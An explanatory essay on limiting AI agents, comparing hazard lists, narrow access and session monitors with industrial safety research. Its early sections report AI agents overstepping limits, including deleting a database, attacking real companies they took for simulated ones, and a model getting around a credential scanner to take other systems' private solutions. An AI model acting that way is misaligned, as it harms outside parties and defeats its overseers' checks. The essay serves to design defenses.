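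In those four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. A hazard list would have helped little, because a model that thinks every company it encounters is simulated would not see that a rule against attacking real companies applies.

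The false information also affected the model's judgment, but it doesn't fully explain the model's actions. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, then had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, by contrast, the models had tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such offensive actions are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

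### What would have prevented each case

| Case | Would narrower access have prevented it? | Would a list written beforehand have included it? | Did judgment fail, or was it never engaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Yes, with read-only access | Yes, the user had forbidden it | Unclear, since the model had lost the instruction |
| PocketOS database | Yes, with a token for domains only | Very probably | Failed |
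| Results posted publicly | Only if the sandbox had held | Yes, "only to Slack" ruled it out | Failed |
| Hugging Face breach | Only with stronger isolation | Yes for attacking outsiders, perhaps not for agents leaving messages | Failed in many agents and held in some |
| False police tip | Yes, with a browser that can't submit forms | No, the actual list missed it | Probably never engaged |
| Break-ins in a "simulation" | Yes, if the internet had been off as intended | Yes, but the model took real targets for simulated ones | Misled at first, then failed in a clearer version |

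Only the police tip happened mainly because a hazard was missing from a list. In the other cases, the agent did something that someone had forbidden or could easily have forbidden. After an incident, a firm should therefore check whether its hazard list was applied before adding to it. But hindsight makes a missing rule look obvious, and incidents become news partly because everyone can see that they were wrong, so these collections are unlikely to include unlisted hazards that nobody recognizes as harmful.

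None of the six cases involved an outside attacker, so a filter for planted instructions would not have helped.

Narrower access would have helped in every case, but only if the limits held. In the break-even example, the job-scoped agent lost 10 for each hazard that got through, compared with 100 for the generalist. If it escaped its limits in one of every ten such cases, its average loss would rise to 19. Its list would then have to cover 84 percent of hazards, not 70 percent, to match the generalist.

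### Checking single steps and checking the whole task

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. Many safety controls can miss this because they check one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden and asking the user if it is sensitive.

In OpenAI's example, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions. It tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation, but a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then found a way past the scanner and stated, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that this was its purpose. The scanner checked for one kind of text and had no information about the model's goal.

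The invoice agent's €10,000 rule also checks one payment at a time, so the two €9,000 invoices got past it. A rule that added up all payments to a supplier over a month would catch them. That rule could still go on a hazard list, but the payment service would have to keep a record of earlier payments to apply it. Running totals work well when the harm is something a program can count. A limit of ten deletions an hour, enforced by the mail service, would have saved most of Yue's emails.

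Other harmful sequences don't involve a total that can be added up. Muruaga's system can block some of them, but only if someone has listed them. The 24 tools in AgentDojo's simulated office allow almost 8 million sequences of five calls. Nobody could review them all, and whether a sequence is harmful may depend on the task.

Software that remembers earlier refusals can also limit an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a check stops 99 percent of forbidden attempts, and each attempt is independent. An agent that gives up after one refusal gets through 1 percent of the time. One that makes 100 attempts gets through at least once 63 percent of the time, and probably more often if it learns from each refusal. If the software ended the session after three refusals, the agent's chance would fall to 3 percent. The software would have to distinguish refusals from ordinary errors, or it would also end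 sessions whenever a server was briefly down.

To address this, OpenAI had a monitor review the whole session as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue after a false alarm. It uses broad judgment to limit the agent from outside. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, which would have been relevant to Yue's agent.

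OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, though OpenAI gives no figures. It judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to colleagues. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted legitimate work too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

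A monitor of this kind needs time for a pattern to appear. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were active for days, which would have given a monitor many chances to stop them. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, so only a limit on the deletion itself, such as a token with narrower permissions or a mandatory delay, could have saved it.

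## Studies of hazard lists and safety rules in workplaces

Chemical plants and building sites have used written hazard lists for decades, and researchers have compared some of these lists with the hazards workers faced. The results give some idea of how much a careful list can cover. Other researchers have watched what workers do when a rule doesn't fit the job, which matters because an AI agent may take over the job along with the rules.

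### How industry finds hazards

In a job safety analysis, also called a job hazard analysis, someone who knows the work divides a task into steps, names what could go wrong in each, and chooses a precaution. A crew repairing a burst water main, for example, could be hit by traffic while fencing off part of the road, strike an electric cable while digging down to the pipe, or release asbestos while cutting out the damaged section if the pipe is old.

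Going through every step of a job helps people avoid concentrating on the most obvious one. All four lines of the invoice agent's hazard list concern payment. A job safety analysis would also have covered opening the message, which may contain planted instructions, and looking up the supplier, whose entry in the register may be wrong.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with the equipment. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, and US and European safety regulations now rely on it heavily. Pasman and Rogers explain in *HAZOP* that a team of people from different disciplines goes through the plant section by section, using guide words to prompt ideas about how each section could depart from its intended operation. For example, a pump's intended operation might be to move 50 liters of a chemical per minute from a storage tank to a reactor.

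| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | Someone left a valve closed | The pump overheats |
| More | Too much flows | A control valve sticks open | The reaction gets too hot |
| Less | Too little flows | A filter clogs | Another ingredient builds up in the reactor |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back | The pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | The reactor's contents enter the storage tank and react there |
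| Other than | A different liquid flows | A driver filled the tank with the wrong chemical | The reactor gives off a toxic gas |

People who think of a pump as something that moves liquid forward may never consider backward flow. The word "reverse" makes them consider it, and they can then add a one-way valve.

The finance department could do the same with a payment. For "reverse", it would ask when money should flow from the supplier to the firm. One case is a credit note, which a supplier issues when the firm returns goods. An agent that mistook a credit note for an invoice would pay the supplier €500 instead of deducting it, and none of the four lines forbids this. For "other than", the department would ask how someone other than the supplier could receive the money, and a clerk might point out that a letter is enough to change an account in the register.

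The guide words supply only the questions. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas (1985) attributed many omissions to the search depending on people's judgment instead of a fixed procedure that would find everything. The search is also tiring, so Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting sessions to half a day. Attempts to automate the work have had mixed results. Only about 10 to 30 percent of one early system's scenarios were correct and useful.

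### How complete the lists are

To measure a list's coverage, a researcher needs a full set of hazards to compare it with. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, used the hazards that people should have identified given the knowledge of the time. They examined method statements from three British construction projects. These documents describe how a crew will do a task and usually include its risks. At most 6.7 percent of the statements named every such hazard.

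Deciding which hazards a method statement should have named takes judgment. Smith, Beausang and colleagues (2008), in *Subjectivity in data extraction*, had four people read a method statement for removing a bridge deck and estimate the chance that lifting and carrying would hurt someone. Their estimates ranged from 24 to 76 percent. Two of the four knew little about construction, but three engineering students in an earlier test also differed by more than 30 percentage points on some statements. The participants were estimating likelihood rather than listing hazards, but someone who thinks a harm is very unlikely may well leave it off a list.

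Suokas compared HAZOP with other methods of analysis and with real accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, later took 51 incidents from seven Finnish plants and 18 from a database. For each incident, they judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three similar methods would have found.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) estimated the total number of hazards in British military equipment that was still being designed and so had no accident data. Two competing contractors had each listed the equipment's hazards, and the researchers compared the lists using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. The first contractor listed 40 hazards and the second 41, with 35 in common. The second had therefore found 87.5 percent of the first's hazards.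 If it found the same share of all hazards, its 41 came from a total of about 47.

| Study | What it examined | Full set of hazards | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Smith | Method statements, nuclear project | Hazards known at the time | At most 89.9% |
| | Method statements, railway project | Same | At most 72.8% |
| | Method statements, railway and general construction | Same | At most 66.5% |
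| Suokas | HAZOP | Hazards found by other methods | 89% |
| | HAZOP | Real accidents | 71% |
| Suokas and Pyy | HAZOP and three other methods | Factors in 69 incidents | 55% |
| Caseley and colleagues | Two contractors' lists | Capture-recapture estimate | 85% and 87.5% |

The job-scoped agent in the break-even example needed coverage of 70 percent, and these results include figures above and below that. HAZOP's 71 percent is more relevant to a firm than its 89 percent, because methods of analysis can all miss the same hazard. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that capture-recapture has a similar weakness. If both contractors find the easy hazards and miss the hard ones, their lists will overlap a lot, and the estimated total will be too low.

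Comparing a hazard analysis with accidents can overstate or understate how complete the analysis is. Suokas and Pyy knew what had gone wrong, which may have made them too confident that an analysis would have predicted it. But if a plant takes precautions against the hazards on its list, the accidents that still happen will come disproportionately from hazards it missed, so the list will look less complete than it is. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies made after incidents commonly find that earlier analyses had identified only half of the important scenarios, which may be partly due to this effect.

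Coverage also varied with the kind of hazard. The four methods in Suokas and Pyy's study found 66 percent of physical factors but only 49 percent of human ones and 33 percent of those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken beliefs about the state of the plant were the hardest to find. The invoice fraud resembles these more than a leaking pipe, since it works by giving a clerk and a register false information. A finance department should therefore probably expect lower coverage than the overall figures.

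The contractors' lists improved as the project went on. Halfway through, the same kind of estimate suggested that one contractor had found 67 percent of the hazards and the other 49 percent. Even at the end, one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed poor ventilation, neither of which is an obscure hazard.

A firm could use this method before its agent makes any payments. If the finance department lists ten hazards, an outside auditor lists eight, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13, of which they have named 12. The two must work separately, so using the same AI model to write both lists would make the estimate unreliable.

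### What workers notice for themselves

Workers can avoid a hazard that isn't on the list if they notice it. In *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique*, Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014) found that six construction crews initially recognized and communicated 54 percent of hazards. With a new technique for identifying hazards together, the crews named 77 percent while planning the work and another 6 percent while doing it. Experiments cited in *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* (2017) found that workers typically failed to identify and manage more than 55 percent of the hazards around them.

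*Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) found that workers recognized about 47 percent of hazards involving gravity, motion, electricity or temperature, but less than 10 percent of those involving pressure, chemicals or radiation. Some of these less-recognized hazards, such as the pressure inside a pipe, are harder to see than an unguarded edge.

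This affects how many hazards a list and a worker's judgment can cover together. Suppose a method statement covers 66.5 percent of the hazards, as on the weakest of Carter and Smith's projects, and the crew notices 54 percent of the rest. About 15 percent of all the hazards would then be neither listed nor noticed. If every unlisted hazard involved pressure, chemicals or radiation, that share would be more than 30 percent.

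### Rules as limits and rules as resources

A list's coverage matters less if workers don't follow it. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and describes two views of them. In the first, experts write rules in advance as fixed limits on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules develop through the work itself, and workers' competence lies largely in adapting them to varied situations.

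Dekker (2003) had already described these two models in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*. The main evidence for fixed limits came from aviation, which many people see as proof that standard procedures make work safer. One study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that such studies cover only accidents. If pilots depart from procedure about as often on flights that land safely, the departures don't explain the crashes.

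Dekker's evidence for the second model includes the work of aircraft mechanics, who may have half an hour to get a plane ready and may lack the right part or tool. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the procedures were followed, but to mechanics it means that they got the job done despite the obstacles. When workers in a labor dispute follow every rule exactly, work can slow down or stop, so the usual pace must depend on workers departing from some rules. Naval aircraft carriers have an excellent safety record, although researchers found that crews had written down little of how they worked.

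*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites research on the same kind of organization as the carriers, in which even the lowest-ranking crew members could suspend operations. Carrier crews therefore had a clear safeguard for when someone's judgment failed, so the carriers don't show that skilled people need no firm rules.

According to Dekker, a worker whose procedure doesn't fit the situation may cause an accident either by failing to adapt it or by adapting it badly. When a passenger jet caught fire near Halifax, Canada, in 1998, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. Neither pilot could know how serious the fire was or how much time they had. The plane crashed, killing all 229 people aboard.

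Punishing departures from procedure more severely makes the first kind of mistake more common, because workers wait for stronger evidence before adapting. Allowing more freedom without teaching workers how to use it makes the second kind more common. Dekker therefore wants organizations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people to adapt. One airline researcher proposed teaching pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too many. A firm could similarly tell its invoice agent to delay a payment first, and to skip a check only if the delay isn't enough.

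### Where strict rules do better

*The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, reports from earlier research that strict rules suit people who are new to the work and haven't yet learned when an exception is safe. It adds that strict rules are also used as "golden rules", which nobody may break because the consequences would be extreme. The researchers also studied healthcare, construction and logistics through interviews, focus groups and observation. All three industries used both rules from above and freedom for experienced workers. The rules were more common where conditions were controlled, and experienced workers had more freedom where conditions kept changing. Delivery drivers, for example, combined their formal training in lifting with what they had learned from colleagues.

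An AI agent is an expert in some ways and a novice in others. The invoice agent's model has probably learned more about fraud in training than any clerk has on the job, but on its first day it has no information about how the firm deals with its suppliers. The firm should be strictest about such local matters, at least until it has seen how the agent handles them.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson if harm comes long after the act that caused it. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) observed British road maintenance crews, whose vibrating tools can cause vibration white finger, a painful condition. Almost everyone knew someone who had it. Yet workers often dismissed the risk because they had done the job for 20 years without trouble, and some used pneumatic drills without the protective gloves their employer supplied. They wore goggles more readily because eye injuries are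 immediate. A firm may discover a fraudulent payment only weeks later, if at all, so an agent that learned from apparently successful payments could become careless in the same way.

A rule can also give workers clear grounds to stop. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae of Griffith University in Australia spent three months with a water company and went out with six of its repair crews. Five of the crews said some items on that day's safety checklists were impossible. Some ticked these items anyway, some left them blank, and some crossed them out, but they all did the work in much the same way.

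The researchers saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, during a repair beside a railway line where the rules required a rail observer. The worker called for one without opening the checklist. The requirement was clear, and someone else could meet it. But if a crew had stopped over an impossible item, the next crew would have faced the same item.

The crews often stopped for other reasons. Lone workers handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people. They didn't regard this as a safety decision, and nobody made them justify it. An AI agent might likewise stop more readily if it can hand a doubtful invoice to a clerk and is told that this is a normal way to finish its part of the job. The firm would then have to watch for agents that hand over too much.

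### Workarounds in an air force squadron

*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) is a case study comparing the two models of rules in a Dutch air force squadron. The researchers interviewed 12 of the squadron's 55 people and collected 33 situations in which goals conflicted. Usually, following the rules made the squadron less productive. The researchers then checked whether each situation, and any workaround for it, better fitted the first model or the second.

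The formal approach to the 33 situations mostly fitted the first model. Staff had developed routine workarounds for 22 of the situations, and these workarounds mostly fitted the second model. Ten workarounds stayed within the rules. For instance, requesting land for an exercise involved at least two weeks of paperwork, so someone condensed the necessary information onto a single page. The other 12 broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron couldn't see seven of those.

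The researchers rated 19 of the 22 workarounds as improving productivity, four as making the work safer, and four as making it slightly riskier. Three of the four riskier workarounds broke rules. Only one workaround had been checked for new risks, and only one had spread to other units. People who found a better method often had a reason to hide it, which kept the organization from adopting the good workarounds or stopping the risky ones.

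This is weak evidence for the second model as a way to prevent accidents. The researchers chose the squadron because they thought it was good at finding workarounds, and they asked its members what made their work difficult. Such questions bring up rules that get in the way more often than rules that prevent harm without being noticed. The study did not measure accidents, and Dekker co-wrote it. The study does show how little an organization may know about how people use its rules.

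In the second part of their 2013 review, Hale and Borys propose combining the models. Workers would help write the rules and regularly discuss with supervisors which ones no longer fit, and technical, safety and legal experts would advise on changes. Hale and Borys offered the proposal for testing, and the squadron's researchers recommend something similar. Workers could knowingly depart from a rule, but would have to explain why and review the result afterward.

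### What carries over to AI agents

Software can enforce a list more exactly than any supervisor. A repair crew can tick off an item it cannot carry out and continue working, but a payment service that requires a purchase order will reject every invoice without one. This prevents the careless shortcuts that Iszatt-White saw, but also the sensible departures that kept bad rules from doing harm. For example, clerks may always have paid the firm's electricity bill without a purchase order, so nobody needed to change the rule.

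A firm can look for such exceptions before it gives the list to an agent. It could apply each rule to last year's payments and ask the clerks about every legitimate one that the rule would have blocked. Some of these payments would show that the rule needs an exception, while others would reveal a bad habit.

Hazards missing from a workplace list are harder to deal with, because the documents in these studies were written for people who already knew a good deal about the work. On Carter and Smith's weakest project, the method statements omitted at least a third of the hazards, but the crews still knew not to stand under a hanging load. They would also be the ones hurt if they forgot. A low accident rate at a firm with an incomplete list may therefore be largely due to its workers, and the firm can't assume that the rate will stay low when an agent replaces them.

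A language model has much of this common sense but lacks a firm's unwritten knowledge. A clerk may know that one supplier always telephones before changing its bank account, and so may be suspicious of a letter announcing a change. Interviewing the clerks before they move to other work would probably improve the list more than another session with the guide words.

Most of the coverage figures are also for physical hazards, which don't change in response to a list the way fraudsters do. A list that covers 70 percent of frauds when the firm writes it could cover much less a year later, so a finance department has to revise its list more often than every five years, which Pasman and Rogers give as a common interval for repeating a HAZOP.

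Such revisions are easier with an agent in one respect, because a harness can record every tool call, including those that a check refused, whereas the squadron's managers couldn't see many of the workarounds. If the payment service keeps rejecting legitimate invoices for the same reason, the finance department can find the pattern in a day and correct the rule for every copy of the agent at once. The agent could also suggest changes, as workers do in Hale and Borys's proposal. A person should approve them, because a fraudster who can influence the agent could otherwise influence the rules.

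## Accidents and simulator studies where procedures did not fit the event

Operators of a nuclear reactor can't stop work when a procedure doesn't fit, because they have to keep cooling the reactor even when they don't know what has gone wrong. Until 1979, emergency procedures at US reactors were mostly event-based. Each covered one kind of accident, such as a broken pipe, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. That year, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misidentified the accident, and the damage led the industry to write a different kind of procedure.

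### Three Mile Island

Water in the plant's reactor loop carried heat from the fuel in the core to steam generators, where separate water boiled to drive a turbine. The reactor's water stayed liquid at 500 to 600°F because it was under high pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) compares this to a pressure cooker. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady.

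At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the steam generators at Three Mile Island lost their water supply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traced this to workers who, while trying to clear a blocked pipe, had let moisture into the compressed air that controlled some of the plant's valves. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to release the pressure. The reactor then shut down automatically, but fuel keeps producing heat long after a shutdown and still needs cooling.

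The relief valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut. It meant only that the electric power that opened the valve was off. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped, more than a third of the reactor loop's capacity.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing 1,000 gallons a minute into the loop. The operators had no gauge for the water around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. They expected a leak to lower both the pressure and this level. Instead, the pressure fell while the level rose, because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. Steam escaped there and water rose to replace it, while pockets of steam formed elsewhere in the loop.

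The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill with water, which they called "going solid". The rule made sense in ordinary operation because water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam a slight expansion could raise the pressure enough to break something. To keep the pressurizer from filling, they cut the emergency water flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The leak averaged about 320 gallons a minute. The full flow would have more than replaced that water, but the reduced flow left the loop losing at least 220 gallons a minute. Much of the core lost its covering of water and was severely damaged. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that the full flow would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

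The operators had therefore obeyed a prohibition against a real hazard and caused a worse one. They needed to know which hazard mattered more, and a longer list of hazards would not have solved that problem. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found the written procedures confusing enough to support the wrong action. The accident also shows a weakness of external limits that people or agents can override. The automatic pumps were working correctly, but someone with the authority to turn them down misread the situation and did so.

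The operators would have needed better information to make better judgments. The control room displayed the reactor's pressure and temperature, but no instrument combined them to show that the water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

The President's Commission also criticized regulators and the industry for concentrating their studies on the worst accidents, such as a break in a huge pipe. They had automated the response to these accidents because people could not react fast enough. Combinations of small failures got less attention, although they were much more likely and left more to the operators. A finance department could make the same mistake by planning carefully for the theft of its bank login and hardly at all for an ordinary credit note.

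Little radiation escaped from the plant, and the President's Commission expected either no cancer deaths or too few to detect. Its best estimate of the accident's cost was $1 billion to $2 billion.

### An earlier warning at Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced nearly the same failure that later occurred at Three Mile Island. The plant lost water to a steam generator. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the pressure had fallen so far that the reactor's water could boil. The pressurizer level rose to its maximum, as it later did at Three Mile Island, and the operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling.

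After about 25 minutes, an operator realized that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind it. The plant had also been running at only about 9 percent of full power, so its fuel produced far less heat after the shutdown. The better outcome therefore isn't good evidence that the Davis-Besse crew had better judgment. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, defends the operators at Three Mile Island, whose accident began almost exactly like the one at Davis-Besse.

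Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor systems at both plants, warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other conditions. He urged clear new instructions for operators, but none followed.

A list's coverage is usually hard to improve because nobody knows what is missing. In this case, someone had described the gap in writing, but the President's Commission found that nobody carried such warnings through to a decision. A firm that logs every near miss by its agent could fail in the same way if no one is responsible for reading the log and changing the rules.

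### Protecting functions instead of listing events

After the accident, the NRC sent plants new requirements in its *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), usually known as NUREG-0737. Item I.C.1 concerned emergency procedures. In a later draft guide for its reviewers, the NRC (2002) explains that this item calls for steps in an order that works "without first having diagnosed the specific event". The NRC's *Task HF4* describes the same aim, to let operators keep a plant safe during an upset before they know its cause. In 1982 the NRC published NUREG-0899, its guidelines for preparing the new procedures.

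The resulting procedures are symptom-based. Operators watch a small number of vital functions and act when measurements show that one is in danger. Plants with reactors from the manufacturer Westinghouse use six functions, which operators check in a fixed order:

1. Stopping the nuclear reaction
2. Cooling the core
3. Removing heat through the steam generators
4. Protecting the reactor vessel from damage
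5. Keeping the containment building sealed
6. Keeping the right amount of water in the reactor loop

In a simplified example of core cooling, a reactor's water is at 560°F and a pressure of 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi). Water boils at about 650°F at that pressure, so the reactor's water is 90°F below boiling. If the pressure falls to 1,200 psi, the boiling point drops to about 567°F, and the margin shrinks to 7°F although the water's temperature hasn't changed.

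The procedure might require operators to start the emergency pumps whenever the margin is below 50°F and leave them running until it recovers. Operators can follow this rule in several kinds of accident without identifying which one is happening.

| Cause | Pressurizer level | Margin to boiling | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve stuck open | Rises | 7°F | Run the emergency pumps |
| Broken pipe elsewhere in the loop | Falls | 7°F | Run the emergency pumps |
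| Broken tube in a steam generator | Falls | 7°F | Run the emergency pumps |

The operators no longer base their actions on the misleading pressurizer level. They still have to find and close the leak, but the core stays under water while they look.

This is a third option beside a list of events and free judgment. The short list of functions and the action for each measurement are both fixed, so the operators' response is about as predictable as under any other rule. Unlike a list of events, it can cover accidents nobody has thought of, as long as they threaten one of the functions and show up on the instruments. Owners of boiling-water reactors, another common type, value their symptom-based procedures for this reason. Nuclear Engineering International reports that these procedures apply beyond the accidents engineers have calculated, including to sequences of events that seem extremely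 unlikely.

The invoice agent's firm could borrow the idea. One function it could protect is sending money only to accounts the real supplier controls. It could measure how long ago an account changed and check whether anyone has confirmed the change by calling the supplier's old telephone number. If the account changed in the past 30 days and nobody has made that call, the payment service would hold the payment. This would stop both the fraudster who deceived the clerk and the malicious email that led Alhindi's coordinator to edit the list of payees, though the two attacks have little in common. It would also delay a legitimate payment to a bankrupt supplier's administrator until someone called.

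The method works when many causes threaten the same few functions, when those functions can be measured, and when a fairly safe response exists. A reactor meets these conditions unusually well. An invoice agent meets them for payments, but an agent that writes a firm's letters may not, because nobody can measure whether a letter will mislead its reader the way they can measure a reactor's pressure.

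Measurements can also be ambiguous. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report by the consulting firm Wood-Leaver and Associates, warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators might still misdiagnose the accident and respond ineffectively. For example, a broken steam pipe outside the reactor loop can cool the reactor's water so quickly that the water shrinks and loses pressure, much as it would in a leak. If operators then inject a lot of cold water, they may raise the pressure in a reactor vessel already under stress from the sudden cooling. For this reason, plants kept some diagnosis in their emergency procedures, which still send operators to instructions for a particular accident once the early checks point to one.

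### What crews worked out for themselves

Many people in the industry thought the new procedures covered so much that operators might need only to read each step and carry it out. Others thought operators still had to understand what was happening. To find out, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews in the training simulators of two US plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, including those then running the reactors, went through two emergencies, which gave the researchers 38 cases to analyze. They looked for things the crews did that no step had called for.

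Both plants ran a version of each emergency. In one, water leaked from the reactor loop into a neighboring system built for lower pressure. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve on the pressurizer was leaking, a milder form of what had happened at Three Mile Island.

| Simulated emergency | What the procedures left out | What most crews did |
|---|---|---|
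| Leak that bursts a pipe in another building | How to find and isolate the leak, though one step asked crews to do so | Found the leak and tried to isolate it |
| Leak that spreads into a third system | A dependable route to the right procedure, and any advice on the third system | Found the leaks and tried to isolate them |
| Steam generators stay without water | Any advice on the leaking valve, and clear advice on starting a safety system | Found the leaking valve, but waited for a clearer instruction before starting the system |
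| Steam generators get their water back | A warning that later steps would cut the water off again | Recognized that some of the steps were wrong and should not be followed |

In the second row, a suitable procedure existed, but crews who followed the steps as written could not always get to it. Some noticed they were going in a loop and found another route. Crews also used plant diagrams and alarm printouts, which were not part of the procedures' instructions. In the last row, according to the background document for the procedures, such a conflict could arise and was left to the operators' judgment.

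These cases support using judgment alongside a good set of rules, but crews reasoned less well when a decision involved a tradeoff. In the third emergency, starting the safety system would have dealt with the leaking valve but might have delayed the return of water to the steam generators. A note in the procedure allowed crews to start the system if conditions "degraded". Most didn't realize that this gave them a choice, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. Most crews let conditions worsen to a limit for which the procedure gave explicit instructions. A firm that writes "use your judgment if something looks wrong" into an agent's prompt could get a similar result if the rest of the prompt consists of exact thresholds.

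In the fourth emergency, the leaking valve lowered the pressure. Two crews had been cooling the reactor, which also lowers pressure, so they blamed the cooling and decided not to start the safety system. An agent that has just changed something may likewise attribute every odd result to its own change.

In each emergency, at least one crew had trouble finding the source of the problem and responding properly. Roth and colleagues put the failure rate at about 10 percent. With only ten or so crews per emergency, one failure is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the figure is too uncertain to use in the break-even formula. The researchers also designed the emergencies to be difficult and did not test crews without procedures, so the results provide little evidence about how often procedures have gaps or how much worse crews would have done without them.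 Roth and colleagues think the procedures have greatly reduced how much operators have to work out under pressure.

Following a procedure also takes attention. In an earlier, smaller experiment for the same NRC project, the two leaks were presented to crews of training instructors and to CES, an early AI program that simulated an operator's reasoning. CES detected problems sooner and traced their consequences more thoroughly. Its reasoning was not tied to the procedures, whereas the instructors reasoned about the cause mainly when the procedures left them time. A firm can avoid this conflict more easily than a power plant can. It could have one agent carry out the steps while another, with read-only access, looks for the cause and reports to a person.

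### A robotaxi that drove on after a crash

A machine without general judgment can fail even more badly when a procedure doesn't fit. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco within a fixed operating domain, the streets and conditions it had designed them for. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her, then stopped.

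The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and General Motors and reported in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, so it moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

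Pulling over is usually safer because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But the software's procedure was event-based, meaning that the right response depended on identifying the type of collision. The software identified the wrong type and pulled over, which added to the woman's injuries.

A function-based rule might have required the taxi to stay still after any impact until it had accounted for every person it had seen nearby. This would have protected the woman even if the taxi misjudged the collision. It would also have left more taxis standing in traffic after minor bumps, and city officials were already complaining about robotaxis blocking the road. Cruise recalled the software and changed it so its cars would stay still in a similar crash.

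Road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault beforehand. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5. A firm that tests an agent on a few thousand invoices is likewise unlikely to learn how it handles rare frauds.

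The case is weaker evidence about language-model agents with narrow tools. If asked, a general-purpose model would almost certainly answer that a driver should look for an injured person before moving the car. Cruise's software had no such common knowledge and could rely only on its classification of the crash.

### Harm from departing from sound procedures

People studied these accidents because they went badly, so the accidents, like the records of AI agents in use, show how a procedure can fail but not how often. Other plants had used event-based procedures without a disaster, and the President's Commission noted that it had investigated only one accident at one plant.

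Counting only accidents can also make following procedures look more dangerous than it is. Suppose crews follow the procedure in 950 out of 1,000 emergencies and depart from it in the other 50. If four crews that followed it and one that departed from it have accidents, then crews followed the procedure in 80 percent of the accidents. But 2 percent of the crews that departed from it had an accident, compared with about 0.4 percent of those that followed it. Dekker objected to blaming crashes on pilots' departures from procedure because nobody had counted departures on safe flights, and the same objection applies to blaming crashes on the procedures.

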